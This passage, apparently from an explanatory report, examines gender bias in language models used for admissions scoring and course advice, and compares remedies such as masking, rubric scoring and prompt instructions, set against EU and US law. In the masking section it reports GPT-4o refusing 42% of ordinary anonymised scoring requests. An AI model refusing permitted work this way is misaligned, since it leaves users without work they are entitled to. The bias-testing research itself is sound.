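As with scores, the gap in each count is the average paired difference. If the differences in ability claims have a standard deviation of 2, detecting an average gap of one claim takes about 32 applicants. Suppose that, over 32 records, Emma's versions average 6.1 ability claims and James's average 7.2. The gap is then 1.1 claims in favour of the male versions, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 1.8. The two sets of female texts should differ by close to zero on average.

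Removing names from a reference letter may not hide the applicant's gender. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained models to guess applicants' gender from 8,992 real letters after neutralising names, pronouns and similar words. They take the models' accuracy of up to 68% as a sign that the letters still reveal gender, but always guessing "male" would have been slightly more accurate, because 69% of the letters were for men. The words they linked to women, such as "emotional" and "humanitarian", are more informative than the accuracy figure.

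Matched pairs make it easier to test whether the texts reveal gender, because exactly half of them are about women. The reader can guess the gender behind each of the 64 texts, and should get about 32 right by chance. More than 40 correct guesses would suggest that the wording gives gender away, or that someone missed a pronoun.

A student can run a smaller version of this test in a few minutes by asking for help twice and changing the gender the second time. One pair of answers can't show that the model is biased, but if the tractor appears only in James's version, Emma can put it back in hers.

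## Deciding which gaps to correct, and correcting them

Emma can restore a missing tractor herself, but a university with thousands of applicants needs a policy. It first has to decide which gaps are wrong, because some corrections create new unfairness. Closing every gap can lead a model to pass over stronger applicants, and requiring equal numbers of men and women can mean treating identical files differently.

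### Equal treatment and equal outcomes

Rozado distinguishes individual fairness from group fairness. Individual fairness means treating people with the same record alike regardless of gender, while group fairness can mean treating them differently to bring men's and women's results closer together.

The best argument for equal treatment is that applicants should be judged only on their own records. James didn't cause the shortage of women in engineering, and if he loses a place because of it, he alone bears the loss.

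The best argument for equal outcomes is that an applicant's record may already reflect unfair treatment. If Emma's school steered girls away from advanced mathematics, her file is weaker than it would have been. A model that treats equal files equally will pass that disadvantage on, even though a test using equal files would show no gender gap.

An invented example shows how the two standards can conflict. A model admits 80% of the applicants who would complete a course and 20% of those who wouldn't, whatever their gender:

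| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would complete the course | 60 | 40 |
| Admitted and would complete it | 48 | 32 |
| Admitted but wouldn't complete it | 8 | 12 |
| Total admitted | 56 | 44 |

The model makes mistakes at the same rate for both groups, but it admits more women, and 86% of the women it admits would complete the course, compared with 73% of the men. As Rozado notes, no imperfect model can equalise both error rates and the completion rates of admitted students when the groups differ in how many people would succeed. To admit 50 of each, the university would have to turn away six of the women and take six more men. Isley and colleagues likewise object to methods that remove all information about gender from a model's data, because these push the share of women admitted towards their share of applicants, which penalises whichever group is stronger.

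In practice, the two standards agree more often than this suggests.

If a model's advice includes a women's scholarship for Emma but not for James, the advice is accurate, because James can't apply. Hiding the scholarship from Emma wouldn't help James, though someone who believes in strict equal treatment may object to the scholarship itself. The university shouldn't correct this gap, but it should check that the advice to James includes the awards he can apply for.

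**An engineering course with few women.** A model fails both standards if it suggests engineering to 20 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men with identical files. The standards differ on whether the model should suggest it to more women than men. There is a decent case for some extra encouragement in advice, since adding a course to Emma's list takes nothing away from James. Extra points in admissions are harder to defend because places are limited.

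**An unexplained admission gap.** Gemini 2.5 Flash admitted female versions 4.3 percentage points more often than male ones. Equal treatment clearly rules this out. A supporter of equal outcomes might welcome it in engineering, but should still worry that nobody chose this preference and that it may also apply in courses where most students are women. A university that wants to favour an underrepresented group should say so, decide by how much and check that it's legal, rather than rely on a side effect of a model's training.

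A sensible policy is therefore to correct any admission gap that the university hasn't openly and lawfully chosen, and any difference in advice that is unrelated to what the student said or is eligible for.

### Are people any better?

There seems to be no published study that gave human counsellors or admissions officers the same matched files as a model. Benedetto and colleagues did not compare models with human counsellors, so they draw no conclusion about whether models give more or less biased advice than people do.

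The closest evidence on admissions comes from Isley and colleagues. Their models' gap in favour of women nearly vanished with fuller information about the applicants, so the researchers infer that the human readers who gave the past scores weren't biased. That is reasonable but indirect, because nobody gave those readers male and female versions of the same file.

Comparing admissions officers directly with the model would be fairly easy. Each officer would read only one version of each file, and the model would score the same files under the same instructions. If the officers favoured women by 0.3 points and the model by 0.1, replacing the officers with the model would reduce the gap without removing it. A university would still want to correct the model, partly because one model can apply the same preference to every applicant, while different officers' preferences may partly cancel out.

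### European law

The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI in education as high-risk, including systems intended to "determine access or admission" to educational institutions. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, badly designed systems could perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination, including discrimination against women.

The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives examples of which systems are high-risk. A system that evaluates applications is high-risk if its recommendation can influence the decision, even when a person makes the final choice. Software that only organises or translates files can be exempt. A tool that recommends courses and universities to school students based on their stated interests is not high-risk, because it only informs the student's own decision.

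An essay scorer like Virginia Tech's would therefore probably be high-risk in the EU, while a chatbot that steered Emma away from engineering probably wouldn't be. The Act's heaviest duties apply to admissions, although steering by a chatbot is harder to notice. The details could change, because the Commission's examples aren't the text of the law, and Limante (2026), in *AI in Education*, links to a consultation on draft guidelines for this classification.

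The EU AI Act's high-risk rules for education will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The regulation took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Existing laws on discrimination and data protection still apply.

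Once the rules start, companies that provide high-risk systems will have to look for, prevent and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The amended Act lets them process sensitive personal data for this purpose, but only if synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't work. Ethnicity and health are among the EU's special categories of sensitive data, but gender isn't, so this permission matters mainly for tests that combine gender with one of those categories. Even then, testers often don't need it if they use matched pairs of invented applicants.

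According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions based on such systems. But an explanation may not expose a gender gap. Christopher Taylor's rejection looked reasonable until someone compared it with Christina's admission.

### American law

Title IX of the Education Amendments of 1972 bars sex discrimination in education programmes that receive federal money. In admissions, it applies only to vocational, professional and graduate education and to public undergraduate institutions, except those that have admitted only one sex since they were founded. Undergraduate admissions at private colleges are therefore exempt.

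Title IX thus covers undergraduate admissions at Virginia Tech, which is public, but not at Caltech, which is private. It covers admissions to master's programmes at both. A private college that used a biased model to choose undergraduates might still break a state law, but it wouldn't violate Title IX's rule on admissions. The exemption covers only admissions, so the college still can't discriminate against students once they enrol.

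Title IX's regulations also bar sex discrimination in counselling. A public high school that gave its students a biased chatbot for course advice could therefore violate the regulations, but a student who used the same chatbot at home would have no claim against the school. The regulations restrict scholarships for one sex too, with exceptions for some established by wills and trusts.

Isley and colleagues left gender out of their models' data because they think an American university probably couldn't legally include it. They cite the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against Harvard and the University of North Carolina. That case was about race, so it is less settled how far its reasoning extends to gender.

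### Masking

Masking removes names, pronouns and other gender cues before the application goes to the model. If Emma's and James's files become the same text, the model has no basis for treating them differently.

Hoffstedde and colleagues tested this in their Japanese hiring study. They took 60 real American résumés, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 convert them to the standard Japanese format, and gave each one 12 male and 12 female names. Five models then scored every résumé for two jobs, such as finance manager and secretary. A privacy filter replaced every name with a placeholder meaning "private person".

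In the models that could be compared, masking names reduced the female versions' lead from 0.139 points to about 0.004 on a ten-point scale. Masking hardly changed the male versions' scores, which suggests that the models had been raising scores for female names more than lowering them for male ones.

Removing the names was bound to close the gap, apart from random variation, because the two versions of the prompt differed only in the names. Even with the temperature at zero, identical prompts received different scores a surprising 17% of the time.

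Masking also unexpectedly led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder, apparently because of its safety training, so the researchers had to leave the model out of the comparison. An applicant number might avoid the problem, but a university should test its own placeholder before using it.

Real files contain more than a name, and the other details can also reveal gender. Isley and colleagues trained models to guess applicants' gender from real applications with neutral wording, and the models' AUC was 81.2%. This means that, given one man's file and one woman's file chosen at random, the model would rate the man's as more likely to be male 81.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

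These leftover clues matter most when a university trains its own model on past scores. If earlier readers marked women down, the model can learn to mark down whatever still distinguishes women's files. A ready-made model wasn't trained on those scores, so masking should work better for it, though hobbies and turns of phrase could still influence it. Removing only the gender field is less effective than masking, since Rozado found that most of the preference for women remained when names were left in.

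A matched-pair test should start before the masking step. The researcher runs both versions of the file through the masking software and compares the outputs. Any difference is a gender cue that the software missed. The outputs can be identical and still contain clues to the real applicant's gender, so Rozado also recommends monitoring the results for men and women.

### Gender-neutral wording

Students can mask their gender themselves by leaving it out of the questions they ask. This is easy in English, but in Italian there are two ways to do it, and one works better than the other.

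One is to end words with an asterisk or ə, which gave students lists close to those for women. The other is to avoid gendered words altogether, as in "Devo scegliere un corso di laurea" (I have to choose a degree course), which was the no-gender baseline in the Italian test. This table shows how far each first-person request moved the recommendations from that baseline, using the researchers' broader measure of subjects:

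| Wording | Distance from baseline |
|---|---|
| Masculine endings | 0.16 |
| Asterisk or ə | 0.68 |
| Feminine endings | 0.89 |

The asterisk and ə looked much better on the STEM score, where their distance from the baseline was only 0.23. A developer who checked only that score might recommend a wording that still changes which subjects a student sees.

Avoiding gendered words gave students nearly the same advice that men received. That may help a woman who wants to hear about engineering, but it doesn't make the advice neutral. In the English version of the Chinese ranking test, however, leaving gender out gave results closer to those for women.

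### Telling the model to ignore gender

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction such as "ignore the applicant's gender" to the prompt, which a university can do without access to the model's internals. The instruction is meant to make a biased answer less likely, but the applicant's name remains in the prompt and can still affect the answer.

Hoffstedde and colleagues told the models in Japanese to ignore the candidate's name and gender completely, not to infer gender from the name, and to judge only skills, experience and achievements. The average gap in favour of women fell from 0.162 to 0.137 points, a change that chance could easily explain.

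Telling the models to ignore gender reduced the gap for GPT-4o from 0.383 to 0.287 standard deviations of the paired differences, for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.310 to 0.242, and for DeepSeek-V3 from 0.153 to 0.081. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap rose from 0.072 to 0.125. All five models significantly favoured women after the instruction, including Llama, whose gap hadn't been significant before.

The instruction's effect is uncertain. The confidence interval runs from a reduction of 0.068 points to an increase of 0.021, so the instruction may have removed up to about 40% of the original gap, but it almost certainly didn't remove most of it. The researchers tried only one wording, and another might work better. However, they cite earlier work in which small changes to a prompt altered or even reversed a bias, so a university that finds a successful instruction should test it again whenever it edits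 anything else in the prompt.

### Stating the student's background

A student can also give the model information that is more relevant than gender. If Emma says that she has top marks in physics and wants to build machines, those facts should outweigh a stereotype.

Shailya and colleagues tried this by adding a sentence to the student's request. The sentence named a field of study and described a strong academic record "with distinction and stellar internships". The three small models still steered women and transgender engineering students towards social policy. The researchers give no figure for how much the extra sentence helped, so it may have reduced the steering.

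Concrete details reduced bias in the counselling study by Adamczyk and colleagues, though it didn't cover fields of study. It's still worth telling a chatbot about grades and interests, if only because the advice will be more useful. But this remedy does little for students who don't yet know what they want.

Adding a sentence to the prompt can also have unintended effects. In a separate test, Shailya and colleagues asked the same models for universities that were "regionally accessible". The average prestige score fell from 0.59 to 0.30 for Gemma, from 0.85 to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.74 to 0.50 for Mistral. Some drop was to be expected from a narrower search, but the result shows why any new prompt should also be tested for the quality of its advice.

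### Changing the temperature

Raising the temperature makes a model's answers more varied. The model gives every possible next piece of text a raw score z, and the temperature T controls how strongly those scores affect the choice:

probability of option i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the model is choosing between nursing and engineering. For Emma, nursing scores one point higher than engineering, and for James it scores one point lower. The temperature changes the size of the gap:

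| Temperature | Nursing for Emma | Nursing for James | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| 0.6 | 84% | 16% | 68 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 46 |
| 2 | 62% | 38% | 24 |

The gap shrinks even though the raw scores stay the same. The model still associates Emma with nursing, but the association affects its output less consistently.

The Italian test compared temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. From 0 to 0.6, the distances between groups on the STEM score fell by an average of 0.19 points, or 26%. Benedetto and colleagues attribute this to an increase, in every group, in lists made up almost entirely of STEM courses. On the broader measures of subject, the distances fell by less than 10%. The researchers conclude that temperature isn't a reliable remedy and warn that higher settings also make the format of the answers less consistent.

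A model that picked courses at random would have no gender gap, but its advice would be worthless.

### Models that learn from past scores

Scoring against a rubric is the most promising remedy for a university that trains its own model, and Isley and colleagues tested it in the most detail. They used 1,112 master's applications, each containing essays, a résumé, transcripts and three reference letters. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20.

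The researchers first built the kind of model that a rubric is meant to replace. They turned each type of document into an embedding, a list of 250 numbers that represents what the text is about. With other data, such as test scores, this gave about 1,000 numbers per applicant. They then trained a simple statistical model to predict the officers' scores by giving each number a weight.

Gender wasn't in the data, but a model trained to predict it from the embeddings could almost always distinguish a man's file from a woman's, with an AUC of 99.6%.

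The researchers then biased the past scores, adding an average of b points for men and taking b points from women. With their estimates filled in, their formula for the resulting gap is

male advantage = −0.67 + 2b × 0.912

The 0.912 reflects how well the model can tell the two versions of a file apart. The formula fitted the measured gaps almost perfectly, and it gives these results:

| Points added for men and taken from women (b) | Predicted gap | Version that scores higher |
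|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | Female |
| 0.37 | 0.00 | Neither |
| 1 | 1.15 | Male |
| 2.5 | 3.89 | Male |

When the researchers hypothetically admitted the top 20% of applicants, the share of women in the class fell to almost zero at b = 2.5. The quality of the class, as measured by the original scores, also fell because the model chose weaker men over stronger women.

Matched pairs alone can miss an unfair advantage, as the row with no gap shows. The past scores in that row favour men by 0.74 points, but the male and female versions score the same because this advantage happens to cancel a gap that was already there.

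### Why fair scores produced a gap

The 0.67-point gap without added bias probably came from information that the officers used but the embeddings did not capture.

Suppose officers give two points for public service, which 60% of female applicants and 30% of male applicants have done. If the model's inputs reveal gender but not public service, it will learn to give women 0.6 points more on average, because that improves its predictions. If a researcher then changes a woman's file into a man's, the score drops by 0.6 points, although the officers would have scored both versions the same. Once the inputs include public service, gender no longer improves the predictions and the gap disappears.

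For a model of this kind, the researchers show that

male advantage = Σ (shift in feature j × weight of feature j)

where the shift is how much a number changes, on average, when the female version becomes the male one. A gap needs features that change with gender and also help to predict the score. The features don't have to cause success, and the past scores don't have to be unfair.

One simple correction is to score both the male and the female version of every file and average the results, which guarantees a gap of zero. At b = 0, however, the model's preference for women was a proxy for real strengths that it couldn't observe. Averaging removed that proxy without replacing it, and the resulting class had substantially fewer women and weaker academic preparation than the one chosen with a rubric.

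### Scoring against a rubric

With a rubric, the university decides what should count and gives the model only that. Isley and colleagues worked with admissions staff to define 396 measures:

| Part of the application | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Previous study | 335 | Grades in calculus or microeconomics, honours |
| Reference letters | 39 | Strength of endorsement, technical skills mentioned |
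| Essays | 14 | Clarity, whether the essay answers the question |
| Work history | 8 | Seniority, time spent in different sectors |

Models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series filled in each applicant's measures, none of which recorded gender. A statistical model then learned from past scores how much weight to give each measure.

The gap between male and female versions was virtually zero at every level of added bias. This tested the language models as well as the statistical model, because the language models filled in the rubric separately for each version. If they had rated the same reference letter as a stronger endorsement for James than for Emma, the gap could have reappeared.

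At every level of added bias, the rubric also selected the class that was best by the original scores and most balanced by gender. The share of women stayed stable even when the past scores were heavily biased against them.

The models that used embeddings predicted the *altered* scores better than the rubric did, because they could use gender to predict the unfair part. The rubric was better at predicting the *original* scores, and adding embeddings to it made those predictions worse. A university that judged its models by how well they matched biased past decisions would therefore pick the wrong model.

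A rubric can still carry bias through its weights. If past readers undervalued public service because women did more of it, the model will undervalue it too. Emma and James would get the same score, but women as a group would lose out. The experiment added bias that depended only on gender, so it didn't fully test this problem. Isley and colleagues also point out that a rubric takes a lot of time and expertise to build, and that it doesn't let a university take gender into account where the law allows it.

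These results may not apply to pasting a rubric into a chatbot, because the model would probably see the whole application, including the name, while deciding the overall score. A setup closer to the one tested would use one model to extract the facts and ratings and a separate formula to combine them.

### Testing the correction

Any of these remedies can look successful on the files that a university used to develop it. A proper retest needs new ones:

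1. Before changing anything, decide how large a gap would be acceptable and how much accuracy the university is willing to lose.
2. Write new applications that nobody used to choose or adjust the remedy. Include borderline applicants and each major subject.
3. Make male, female and no-gender versions with every cue that real applicants use, such as names, pronouns and gendered word endings. Add nonbinary versions if the form has that option.
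4. Repeat the test in every language that the system accepts.
5. Run the old and new systems on the same files, from the masking step through to the final decision, several times each.
6. Compare the gaps, the accuracy and the share of requests that each system refuses.
7. Check the results for real applicants by gender after each admissions round.

Past scores may be biased, so they shouldn't be the standard for checking accuracy. Instead, two experienced readers could independently score each file in a sample with the gender cues removed. For advice, the readers could judge whether the recommended courses suit the student's grades and interests. They may have biases of their own, but they won't know which version they are reading.

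Suppose a university accepts gaps of up to 0.1 points and a fall of up to two percentage points in agreement with its readers. It tests three corrections, with these invented results:

| System | Gap (female − male) | 95% interval | Agreement with readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.20 | +0.13 to +0.27 | 84% |
| Instruction to ignore gender | +0.16 | +0.09 to +0.23 | 84% |
| Higher temperature | +0.05 | −0.02 to +0.12 | 71% |
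| Masking and a rubric | +0.01 | −0.06 to +0.08 | 85% |

Only the combination of masking and a rubric passes. Raising the temperature brings the average gap within the limit, but the gap's interval extends beyond 0.1 and the model disagrees with the readers far more often. With the instruction, the gap is probably still too large.

The university should repeat the test after every update to the model, the prompt, the masking software or the rubric. If the provider allows it, the university should keep the same model version for the whole admissions round, so that the same system assesses applicants in January and March. If an update arrives anyway and the new version fails the test, people should read the files until a version passes.
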